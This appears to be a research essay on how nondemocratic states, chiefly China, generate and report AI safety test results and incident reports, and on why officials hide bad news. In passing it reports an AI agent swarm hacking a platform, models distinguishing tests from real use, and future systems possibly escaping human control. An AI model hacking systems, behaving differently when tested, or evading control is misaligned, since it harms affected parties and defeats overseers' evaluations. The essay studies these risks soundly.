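# How nondemocratic states produce and use AI safety expertise, and what international agreements can rely on

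## What would an AI agreement need to learn from a nondemocratic state?

An international agreement on AI risk is a deal in which governments accept limits on how their countries build, test or use artificial intelligence, or promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. No government can watch every laboratory in another country, so each relies at least partly on what the others report about their own systems. Relying on such reports is awkward with any government, but more so with one that faces no free press and no election it could lose. China, the strongest AI developer after the United States, has such a government.

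The United States and China are planning a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents, and they also plan to discuss pre-release assessment and human oversight of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government has announced a way to check what the other reports.

### Test results, accident reports and promises

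The agenda of those talks covers safety evaluations, incident reports and technical commitments, the three kinds of statement that almost any AI agreement would depend on.

A safety evaluation is a test, with a reported result, of whether an AI model can do dangerous things or behaves dangerously. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models, published one on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack from it. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models.

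Moonshot had described its model as comparable to the best American ones, according to Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The low score does not refute that outright, because hacking is only one ability among many. But a company selling a model has a reason to overstate what it can do. Under an agreement that restricted dangerous models, the company would instead have a reason to want a low score.

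A score alone is also not much use to another government. Developers now get much of their improvement after a model's initial training, by refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power when it answers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The same model can look harmless or alarming depending on which version was tested and how hard the testers pushed it, so a useful report would have to include those details.

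An incident report gives notice that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts an event of this kind from July 2026, when a swarm of 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. If the agents had been Chinese and the target an American bank, Washington would have wanted to know very quickly which system was responsible, whether it was still running, and whether anyone had ordered the attack. But when no incident report arrives, the other country can't tell whether a report is missing or there was no incident, a problem that test results don't have.

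A technical commitment is a promise about how a state or its companies will build, test or use AI. The closest existing examples come from industry. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models grow more capable, though most such efforts remain voluntary. A government could turn one of these plans into a promise to other governments, for instance that no company on its territory will release a model before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. It could also promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear decisions. Such promises run for years and cover systems that nobody has built yet, so a single check at the start shows little about whether the state will keep them.

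### Frontier models, open weights and verification

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions in biology. A model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December, so an agreement that listed models by name would quickly go out of date. Nearly all frontier models come from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. A government without its own testers, whether in Washington or Beijing, is therefore usually passing on what a company told it when it reports on a frontier model.

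A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and test the model without asking permission. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model of this kind, and in July Froman and McGuire judged it to be the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model of any kind. Outsiders can therefore examine China's best public model more freely than America's, since the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights what data the developer used, what its own tests found, or what stronger models it has kept back. Publication also cannot be undone, so if a foreign tester finds a dangerous ability a week later, copies will already have spread widely. An agreement meant to prevent such a release would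 need information beforehand, when only the developer and perhaps its government have the model.

Verification means that others check whether a state's report is true or its promise kept. The simplest form is rerunning a test on the same model. Outsiders can also compare records that different parties kept for their own purposes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on where AI capacity is located, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling of AI chips, but customs figures alone cannot prove smuggling or identify who knew about it. This sort of verification works best on things that are large, physical or already public, and badly on an accident inside a closed laboratory.

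### Which states count as nondemocratic

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of economic research, defines a nondemocracy as a state where people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Many such states still hold elections, so classifying a country takes some measurement.

The most widely used measure comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects data from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four groups:

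- Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong here.
- Electoral autocracies hold them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or enough fairness, for the vote to count as free. Russia is one. So, on this measure, are India and Singapore.
- Electoral democracies have free and fair multiparty elections.
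- Liberal democracies add courts and legislatures that constrain the executive, along with protection of civil liberties.

"Nondemocratic" here means the two autocratic groups, which contained 92 countries at the end of 2025, compared with 87 democracies. Nord and colleagues say that, given measurement error, the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. None of the countries whose classification is uncertain matters much for frontier AI.

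The democratic side of this comparison can also change. V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over fifty years that it has lost the higher status. Congress's ability to constrain the president fell most sharply, while elections held up. American voters can therefore still remove a government that lied about an AI agreement, but some of the institutions that would expose the lie have become weaker.

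V-Dem's scale measures how free a country is, not who runs it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, is the standard source on who runs autocracies. Its dataset classifies 280 autocratic regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. A ruling party controls them in a one-party state, a royal family in a monarchy, and one man with a narrow group around him in a personal dictatorship. (Military regimes are another type, but none is near the frontier of AI.) China is a one-party state, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are monarchies, and Russia under Vladimir Putin fits the description of a personal dictatorship. The types matter because a warning about a dangerous model has to reach whoever holds power, and party committees, princes and lone presidents get information in different ways.

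China's classification is less settled than the label suggests. The dataset stops in 2010, before Xi Jinping took over the party, and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) describes personal power on a scale that China has not seen for decades. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* applied an index of eight components, most of them about the balance between a leader and the party or security forces, and placed Xi short of personal dictatorship but moving towards it. Other scholars doubt that personal rule is a separate type of regime, and a rival dataset from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford, leaves out the category. It is probably safest to treat China as a one-party state whose leader has much more personal power than twenty years ago, and to give evidence from before 2012 somewhat less weight for that reason.

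Only a few of these 92 countries matter for frontier AI. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which came third. Computing power is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. In a general comparison in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the top American model led by just 2.7 per cent in March, while the July hacking tests showed a gap of more than forty percentage points. No other nondemocratic state comes close to China on either measure.

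The Gulf monarchies matter mainly as sites for data centres. The US government has authorised exports of AI chips to both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centres of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, though some of this capacity will never be built. A state that hosts other people's computers could one day have to report on who is using them and for what, even if it trains no frontier model itself. Russia matters because it has decades of experience with arms control, which makes it one of the better guides to how a nondemocratic state behaves under a treaty.

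Most of the evidence concerns China because it is the only nondemocratic state with companies near the frontier, models that outsiders have tested and a government already in talks about the risks. Much of what is known about nondemocracies therefore comes from one very large country with unusual technical capacity, and it may not apply to a Gulf monarchy, let alone to India.

### A misinformed government and a lying one

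A state can send out a false report for two reasons. Its leaders may believe the report because a subordinate hid the truth from them (internal distortion), or they may know it is false and choose to mislead other governments (external misreporting).

It is fairly common for leaders not to know what is happening in their own state, even when they have every reason to want the truth. Egorov and Sonin give two examples. Nicolae Ceausescu was visibly surprised by an angry crowd at a rally he had called in 1989 to show his support. Putin apparently ordered the 2022 invasion of Ukraine on poor intelligence about both Ukraine and his own forces.

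A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A one-party state has promised its treaty partners that it will test whether each new frontier model can help someone make biological weapons, and report the result. A company tests its new model, which fails badly by giving usable instructions. Two months later, the partners receive a report that the model passed.

The partners receive the same documents, word for word, in both versions. In one, the company's director had promised the ministry a release date, so after the failed test he told his staff to rerun it with easier questions and reported the better score. The ministry, the leadership and the diplomats all believed it. In the other, the director reported the failure honestly, but the leadership hid it because they thought admitting it would give a rival an advantage.

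Now suppose a foreign laboratory tests the model and finds the danger. If the leaders were misinformed, the partners' most useful response may be to tell them privately and share the data. The leaders did not know about the risk, and they have their own reasons to want it fixed. In the longer run, the state can protect testers who report bad results, set up a second laboratory that does not answer to the same ministry, and let its technical staff talk directly with their counterparts abroad. If the leaders were lying, telling them achieves nothing because they already know. The partners then need access that does not depend on the leaders' goodwill, and they need to make lying worse for the leaders than admitting the failure.

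Let *q* be the chance that a bad result reaches the leadership intact, and *r* the chance that the leadership, having seen it, passes it on. The partners then learn the truth with probability *q* × *r*. In a state with frightened officials and fairly honest leaders, say *q* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.9, they learn it 36 per cent of the time. Threats that make the leaders perfectly honest raise this only to 40 per cent, whereas doubling *q* to 0.8 raises it to 72 per cent. If the two starting numbers are swapped, even perfect internal reporting raises it only to 40 per cent, so changing the leaders' incentives can help much more.

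The two chances also affect each other. If the partners punish a state heavily for every failure it admits, its leaders may punish the officials who reported it. More officials may then hide failures, which lowers *q*, even if the penalty was meant to deter lying.

Real cases will be less clear. Some leaders prefer not to ask. Some reports are false although nobody lied, because the test failed. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so honest testers in any country can miss a dangerous ability. An American company could also deceive the US government, just as the invented director deceived his ministry.

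Outsiders who catch a false report usually won't know whether the state's leaders believed it. They can look for hints in how the state behaves at home. Leaders who believe a model is safe will let their own ministries use it, while leaders who know it failed may quietly restrict it at home and keep vouching for it abroad. An independent test of the model exposes the false report in either case, but the state's partners still have to decide whether to share the result with its leaders or use it against them.

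## Why might a ruler's own officials hide bad news?

The invented director reran a failed test with easier questions because he had promised the ministry a release date. Economists and political scientists have developed theories about why officials in nondemocratic states behave like him, and why rulers who need the truth often fail to get it. Most of these theories are about coups and uprisings, so some parts apply to AI much better than others.

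### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who can force people to praise him cannot tell whether they mean it. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities that held music contests sent him all their prizes, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

The more power a ruler has to hurt people, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. So he knows less about what they think, which gives him more reason to fear them. If he responds with more repression, he learns even less. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, concluded that repression alone cannot keep a dictator in power, and that successful dictators also win the loyalty of some groups while repressing others.

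Wintrobe was writing about what the public thinks of the ruler. A failed safety test is different because the ruler may sincerely want to hear about it. But the official who reports it has to guess whether he will be blamed. The ruler can promise not to blame him, but no court or parliament will hold the ruler to that promise. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) treats this as a general weakness of authoritarian government, in which leaders who face few constraints have trouble making promises that anyone believes.

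### Loyal advisers and competent ones

A ruler also chooses who advises him, and he may have good reason to choose someone incompetent. In a simple model from the survey by Egorov and Sonin, a ruler relies on a lieutenant to tell him whether a threat to his power is serious. Any lieutenant recognises a strong enemy, but an incompetent lieutenant also mistakes many weak enemies for strong ones. The enemy offers the lieutenant a bribe to change sides. A lieutenant who accepts keeps the bribe and escapes punishment if the enemy wins, but is punished if the ruler survives.

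Suppose that half of all enemies are strong and that avoiding punishment is worth 100 to the lieutenant. A competent lieutenant, who identifies 90 per cent of weak enemies, can be 91 per cent sure that an enemy who looks strong really is. He will change sides for any bribe above 10. A lieutenant who identifies only 20 per cent of weak enemies can be just 56 per cent sure, and he won't change sides for less than 80. The two are equally selfish, but the second is more loyal because he doesn't know enough to betray his master safely. As a result of his poor judgment, the ruler wastes money on imaginary threats.

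The model does not apply directly to AI, because an official who knows about a failed safety test usually has no enemy to sell that information to. But a ruler who fills his ministries this way ends up with officials who cannot judge a test, so bad news may not reach him even if nobody hides it.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) extends the argument over a ruler's whole career. Repression makes a challenge less likely today, but it also makes losing power more dangerous, because a successor has more reason to kill a repressive former ruler. As this danger grows, the ruler prefers safer and less able advisers, and his decisions get worse. The danger is lower in a democracy, where a new leader has little power over what happens to the old one. Egorov and Sonin note that Putin gave high-level posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that before the invasion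 he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. These facts fit the model well, but they are weak evidence for it because Egorov and Sonin developed it to explain cases like this one.

Evidence from China is mixed on whether rulers choose loyalty over competence. According to studies in Egorov and Sonin's survey, the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. For the period after Mao, one group of researchers found that the party avoided this problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within, while another found that personal connections mattered greatly at the very top. A study of 12,000 military appointments found that the leadership favoured loyal officers over combat-experienced ones when its worries shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones. By that logic, leaders would want competent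 people in charge of AI if they saw it mainly as a contest with the United States, but not if they saw it mainly as a source of unrest.

Some rulers can also risk having able deputies. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model in which the deputy himself is the threat. In this model, an incompetent ruler, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, does without a deputy. A highly competent ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can keep a talented deputy for years, though Gehlbach thinks such partnerships are rare.

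### Yes men

Officials also distort their advice even when they don't fear for their lives. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers in ordinary firms have a reason to agree with their bosses. In the basic model, as the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate, while an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with his own estimate.

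The employee then gains by guessing what the boss thinks. Suppose he rates the danger of a model at 8 out of 10 and believes his boss would say 4. He might report 6, even if the boss has sincerely asked for an honest opinion. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up performance pay to keep its workers honest.

This distortion depends on nobody learning the truth later. If a second team can rerun a hacking test, the boss can reward the employee for being right, so the employee gains much less by guessing the boss's opinion. A judgment about whether a future system might escape human control is more vulnerable, because years may pass before anyone can check it.

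Better experts do not necessarily give better advice either. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, model an adviser who prefers to keep policy close to where it is. A leader changes policy further on the advice of a known expert, so an expert who dislikes the leader's aims has more to lose by speaking. One of their examples is an American ambassador who knows about corruption abroad but suspects that the president's appointees want to use it against a political rival. He risks reassignment and keeps quiet. Similarly, a tester in Beijing or Washington who finds that a model is very good at hacking might say nothing, for fear that the security services would want the model.

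Small lies are also hard to take back. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models a ruler who sets a target and corrects course using his advisers' figures. Suppose production is 20 per cent below target and an adviser reports 5 per cent. If the adviser tells the truth next month, the ruler will see a sudden collapse and blame him for it, so the adviser keeps lying, and lies more when things get worse. In the model, the ruler's control works for a few months to a year and then deteriorates, while he still thinks he is doing reasonably well. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. However, the model mostly assumes that deception never decreases, so it is better at showing where such lies lead than how common they are.

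### When does hiding a hazard pay?

An official who knows about a hazard can compare the cost of admitting it with the likely cost of hiding it. Let *c* be what an admission costs him, for example a lost promotion. Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a hidden hazard (not, as in the earlier example, the chance that a bad result reaches the leadership), and let *d* be what he then has to pay. He conceals the hazard when

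*c* > *q* × *d*.

With *c* = 10 and *d* = 40, concealment pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent.

Officials have more reason to hide bad news when a state punishes honest admissions (*c*) almost as hard as cover-ups (*d*). Harsher punishment alone does not make concealment more attractive, since doubling both penalties, to *c* = 20 and *d* = 80, leaves the threshold at 25 per cent. Reducing *c* from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold to 12.5 per cent. Raising *d* from 40 to 80 lowers it by the same amount, but an official who has already hidden something will then work harder to keep it hidden, which reduces the chance of discovery, *q*.

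Officials also change jobs. If an official who hides a hazard is only as likely as his successor to be punished when it is discovered, he can expect to gain from hiding it as long as the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent.

An official can also avoid choosing between admitting and hiding a danger by not running the test. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and outsiders would discover the danger 30 per cent of the time. The official's penalty is 10 if he admits the danger, 40 if he is caught hiding it, and 20 if outsiders discover it and he never tested. If he knew about the danger he would admit it, because hiding it carries an average penalty of 12. But his average penalty is 2 if he tests (a 20 per cent chance of 10) and 1.2 if he doesn't (a 6 per cent chance of 20), so he doesn't test. Denisenko and colleagues reach a similar result by another route. They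 find that a rule forcing competent advisers to disclose what they know can discourage them from learning it. An agreement that requires states to publish test results would therefore also have to require specific tests.

A manager in an American company makes the same comparison, as does a government deciding what to tell its treaty partners. Democracies have an advantage mainly in *q*, because journalists, courts and opposition politicians look for hidden hazards. That advantage is smaller for AI than for most hazards, because few of these outsiders can see what happens inside a laboratory.

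### How rulers try to find out anyway

A ruler who suspects his officials of hiding things can look for information that doesn't pass through them. Secret police and digital surveillance can supply it without making it public, but Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who depends on the secret services has to share power and money with them. Free newspapers avoid this problem, but the public reads them too, and may learn that the ruler is incompetent and that other people are angry about it.

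In a 2009 paper, Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin argued that how much media freedom a ruler allows depends partly on oil. A ruler without oil needs officials who do their jobs, and free media help him catch those who don't. A ruler with plenty of oil has less need to know how his officials perform. Their data showed that dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom, but they found no such pattern in democracies. This suggests that Gulf monarchs feel little pressure to let reporters investigate their data centres. The argument explains China less well, because China imports most of its oil and still censors heavily.

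Chinese censorship has been selective. In studies from 2013 and 2014, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors allowed criticism of the government but blocked information that would help people organise. Peter Lorentzen's models from the same years give a reason for this tolerance. Limited protest and some investigative reporting can expose corrupt local officials, and the leadership can tighten the rules when discontent grows.

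Petitions are also useful because they are private. The leadership can learn about a problem from a letter of complaint without the neighbours hearing of it. Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that communist regimes survived longer than most autocracies partly because they built confidential channels for information from below. Local elections can also show which officials people dislike, but they may have other purposes too. In *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (2024), Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen count five functions that researchers have attributed to such elections. Cantú (2022) objects that many of these theories were each inspired by a single country.

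All these channels work best for problems that ordinary people can see. A farmer knows when an official has taken his land, and a town notices a poisoned river. But nobody outside the laboratory notices when an unreleased model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and only a second laboratory is likely to tell the ruler about it.

### What is a "safe" report worth?

Foreign partners usually don't see whether officials have hidden bad results. When they receive a report that a model is safe, they have to decide how much to believe it.

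Take 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 200 models, of which 160 are dangerous and 40 are safe. It passes the other 800, of which 40 are dangerous. Now suppose that officials turn some of the alarming results into "safe" reports:

| Alarming results suppressed | "Safe" reports | Dangerous models among them | Danger after a "safe" report | Danger after a "dangerous" report |
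|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 40 | 5% | 80% |
| Half | 900 | 120 | 13% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | No such reports |

If officials suppress every alarming result, the partners learn nothing from a "safe" report. Suppression weakens a "dangerous" report much less. Even if officials suppress half the alarming results, a published "dangerous" report still means an 80 per cent chance of danger, assuming they hide real and false alarms equally often. If they hid three-quarters of the real alarms and a quarter of the false ones, the figure would fall to 57 per cent, still nearly three times the chance before the test.

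The partners won't know how much bad news the officials suppress. Suppose they think a state is equally likely to publish all its bad news or suppress all of it. Its first "safe" report then implies a 13 per cent chance of danger, the same as if it were known to suppress half. But a single "dangerous" report would prove that the state publishes its bad news, and its later "safe" reports would imply only a 5 per cent chance. A state can therefore make its reassurances more believable by publishing bad news.

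A government could exploit this. In Egorov and Sonin's model of censorship, the most effective propaganda contains just enough truth to keep people believing it. If the partners accept "safe" reports as long as the implied danger stays under 15 per cent, a government could suppress 60 per cent of its alarming results and still satisfy them.

Officials may prefer withholding a bad result to faking a good one. If they withheld half the alarming results, a model reported "safe" would still have a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a model with no report would have an 80 per cent chance. Even if ordinary delays also held up 100 of the "safe" results, the chance for a model with no report would still be more than 40 per cent. But the partners can infer this only if they know which models should have had a report. An agreed list of those models would be useful even to partners who put little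 trust in the reports.

The suppression rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. Researchers have estimated how far some governments falsify economic statistics, but officials may treat AI tests differently. Independent retesting would make the rate much less important.

### Do real autocracies work like this?

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by a co-author of the loyalty model, calls the model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but often cannot support precise forecasts. Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, criticizes the whole field much more harshly. He has lived under authoritarian regimes and writes that the models don't "feel right" to him.

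Przeworski's main complaint is that the rulers in these models only try to survive, through censorship, propaganda and repression. Real autocracies also collect rubbish and regulate traffic, and some have made their people much richer. He finds it hard to believe that the Chinese Communist Party is supported because it manipulates information, when average incomes have increased sixfold since 1978. He also doubts that people act on calculated beliefs. When a friend asked an economics dean in Havana whether she thought Marx's *Capital* was true, she replied that she taught it because it was in the programme.

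Both points weaken the theory in places. A government that wants working power stations has everyday reasons to reward accurate technical reports, and it may treat a failed AI test as an engineering matter. The dean's answer is a problem for the disclosure rule, because an official with her attitude never compares *c* with *q* × *d*. Such an official may report that a model is safe because every earlier report said so. That report is no more reliable than a calculated lie, and changing the penalties may improve it less than it would improve a report from an official who weighs them.

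But Przeworski directs most of his criticism at models of popular support, and says he does not object to formal modelling as such. He even agrees with Wintrobe on the central point, since he thinks neither rulers nor outsiders can tell from surveys what people in an autocracy really believe. His critique also does not affect the arithmetic of "safe" reports, which holds regardless of why officials suppressed a result. Egorov and Sonin accept that their models simplify, but reply that without a model it would have been difficult to show consistently how repression and the demand for loyalty reinforce each other.

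In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, a discussion paper from the Pearson Institute in Chicago, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) question Wintrobe's theory. They accept that repression hides discontent, but doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure, because it also makes revolts easier to crush.

Suppose a ruler has a 30 per cent chance of being popular, and popular rulers always get cheering crowds. If only one unpopular ruler in ten gets them too, as in a mild regime, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 81 per cent. If nine in ten do, as in a very repressive regime, the chance rises only to 32 per cent. In the mild regime, he and his opponents can both believe the crowd, so they leave him alone. In the very repressive one, he ignores the cheering and sends out the security forces, and has little to lose by doing so. The serious danger is in regimes between these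 two, where he may gamble that the cheering is real and his opponents that it is fake. Managed elections can reduce the danger by giving both sides better evidence of his popularity.

Their result shows that more repression does not always leave a ruler less secure. It does not show that officials tell him the truth, because the model is built on the assumption that repression destroys information. Elections, the proposed remedy, would not solve the problem for AI, because they can measure a ruler's popularity but not whether an AI model is dangerous.

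An earlier version by Gehlbach and Luo (2022), also called *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, went further, arguing that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment precisely enough to get whatever level of self-censorship he wants. A ruler with that much control could jail his critics and still get engineers to report failed tests, provided the engineers believed he wouldn't punish them for it.

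## When do nondemocratic rulers listen to experts?

It is hard to say how often nondemocratic rulers get honest advice in practice, because few researchers have observed them being advised. *The vicious circle of policy advisory systems and knowledge regimes* (Bakir, 2023) reviewed selected articles from 1992 to February 2023 on policy advisory systems, meaning the civil servants, academics, think tanks and consultants who advise a government. It found that researchers had mostly studied these systems in established democracies, while established autocracies largely remained "black boxes". The articles came from a single index of social science journals, most of which publish in English, so the review probably missed work in Chinese, Russian and Arabic.

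Bakir proposes a "vicious circle" as a preliminary framework for how autocracies produce policy advice. Krizsán and Fekete, who cite Bakir's review, write that experts in countries turning autocratic tend either to align with the regime and look like its lackeys, or to face state scrutiny, exclusion and sometimes blacklisting. This split can reinforce itself, because a ministry that shuts out its critics hears fewer objections and so has less reason to let them back in.

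Elected governments also sideline some experts. *Policy Knowledge Production in De-democratizing Contexts* draws on interviews with think tanks in Hungary and Poland. As democracy eroded there, governments favoured short-term advice that matched their ideology and pushed other experts aside. But their control was incomplete, and think tanks that opposed them survived.

### Hired experts in the Gulf

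*Adviser to the King* (Jones 2019), the most detailed study of how nondemocratic rulers take advice, covers the Gulf monarchies, which hire large numbers of foreign consultants and academics. Jones interviewed more than 65 expert advisers and watched some of them with members of ruling families at palace events. The fieldwork took nineteen months between 2009 and 2017, and Jones was based mainly in the United Arab Emirates but also visited the other five monarchies. Most of the advisers were foreigners, and many worked on school reform.

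New advisers were often frank. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote a report on Bahrain's schools that one adviser called "quite thorough, revealing things that were very embarrassing". Tony Blair's firm gave the emir of Kuwait a report that another adviser called scathing, but people soon forgot both reports.

Advisers became less frank as they learned how little protection they had. A ruler could dismiss them without explanation, and foreigners could lose their visas. Advisers also took the blame when reforms failed. The American research organisation RAND gave Qatar's leaders options for reforming their schools and the emir chose among them, but when the reform went wrong, it became known as "the RAND reform". Rival princes and ministers had their own teams of experts, any of which could take over a contract. Few advisers described lying outright, although one former consultant in Abu Dhabi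 admitted having "made up some performance indicators". More often they raised a problem once and then dropped it, or softened it in a cheerful presentation.

This silence made rulers overconfident. One adviser in the Emirates planned to reform all the schools in seven years. While the adviser was on holiday, the education minister cut the plan to five years, and by the adviser's second day back, the ruler of Dubai had cut it to three. The adviser had doubts but went along. When another adviser warned members of the ruling elite that no country had reformed its schools without a lot of time and commitment, they replied, "Excellent! Then we will be the first."

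Jones argues that an impossible plan can look possible when a famous team of experts doesn't object to it. When the plan fails, the ruler blames that team and hires another. In Bahrain, PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey and made some of the same recommendations.

A ruler can badly misjudge what his government can do even when his data is accurate and nobody hides facts from him. A state with advisers like these might sincerely promise its treaty partners a working system for testing AI models within a year, when its own specialists privately expect it to take three.

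The interviews are limited evidence. Advisers had a reason to blame clients for the advisers' own silence, and Jones did not interview a matching group who worked for democratic governments, where consultants may also stay silent to keep their contracts. Still, several admissions made the advisers themselves look bad, so they are easier to believe. Jones expects less overconfidence in autocracies that have less money or review their projects more carefully, so the pattern may be weaker in China than in Qatar.

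Gulf rulers also believed that top experts would make their reforms more popular. Jones tested this on students at two universities in Kuwait City, who read an invented news article about a reform and then gave their opinion of it.

| Students | What the article varied | Average support for the reform (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | Whether international experts were helping | No experts 0.67; experts 0.63 |
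| 200 women | The experts' nationality | Kuwaiti 0.71; Chinese 0.71; American 0.63 |
| 167 men | How long the experts had been in Kuwait | Ten years 0.71; arrived yesterday 0.49 |

In the first experiment, reading about experts reduced students' support for both school reform and infrastructure. The gap between these students and the other group widened to eight points after the students read that a similar project in the Emirates had failed. Students who read about experts also reported slightly less patriotism, but they were more optimistic about technology. They guessed that Kuwait, which has never had a Nobel Prize winner, would produce about ten in the next ten years, while the other group guessed six.

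In the second experiment, Chinese experts did as well as local ones, which suggests that Kuwaitis don't simply dislike foreigners. Jones suspects that people have grown tired of Western consultants whose projects come to nothing, but the experiments did not test that explanation. The third experiment had no group that read about a reform without experts, so it cannot show whether long-serving experts win support or only lose less of it.

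A drop of about five points among students in one city is weak evidence. Kuwait also had an elected parliament at the time, which argued with ministers in public, so its students may have been more willing than Saudis to doubt a government plan. Still, the results suggest an awkward choice for rulers, because the public trusts experts who have stayed for years, and the interviews suggest that these experts are the least likely to speak up. A later essay, *All the King's Consultants* (Jones 2019), advised experts to focus on fact-finding and to be more willing to leave when leaders ignore them.

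### Soviet scientists and nuclear weapons

Soviet physicists could not leave as a hired consultant can, but some of them had much more influence. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study their part in Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He concluded that scientists and activists with contacts across the Iron Curtain were at times crucial in moderating that policy. Abrams (2001), in a favourable review, credited them with at least part of the change.

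Many of these contacts began at the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's approval to attend. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) cites a 1960 request from the party's files, in which the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed to the Central Committee that a delegation be sent to a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. The approval requirement limited who could go, but it probably also made leaders more willing to trust what the delegates told them afterwards.

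Some scientists wrote to the leader directly. A speaker in To Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* recalls that Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, sent Nikita Khrushchev several letters about radioactive fallout. In 1963 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The argument against missile defence was less obvious, since shooting down incoming missiles sounds harmless. American scientists thought missile defences would make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each and can each shoot down 200. If one strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads, it can shoot down the remaining 200. Both then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to build more warheads in the meantime.

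In 1964, American scientists argued against missile defenses to their Soviet counterparts and proposed a treaty to limit them. According to von Hippel's *Arms control physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. *Communicators in the Cold War* also credits Pugwash and a related US–Soviet study group with radically changing the Soviet government's position.

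Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines each step of this story. There is good evidence that the Americans changed at least one important person's mind. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. The evidence for the next step is much weaker. Soviet scientists had ways of reaching Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues, but very little evidence survives of what the scientists told them.

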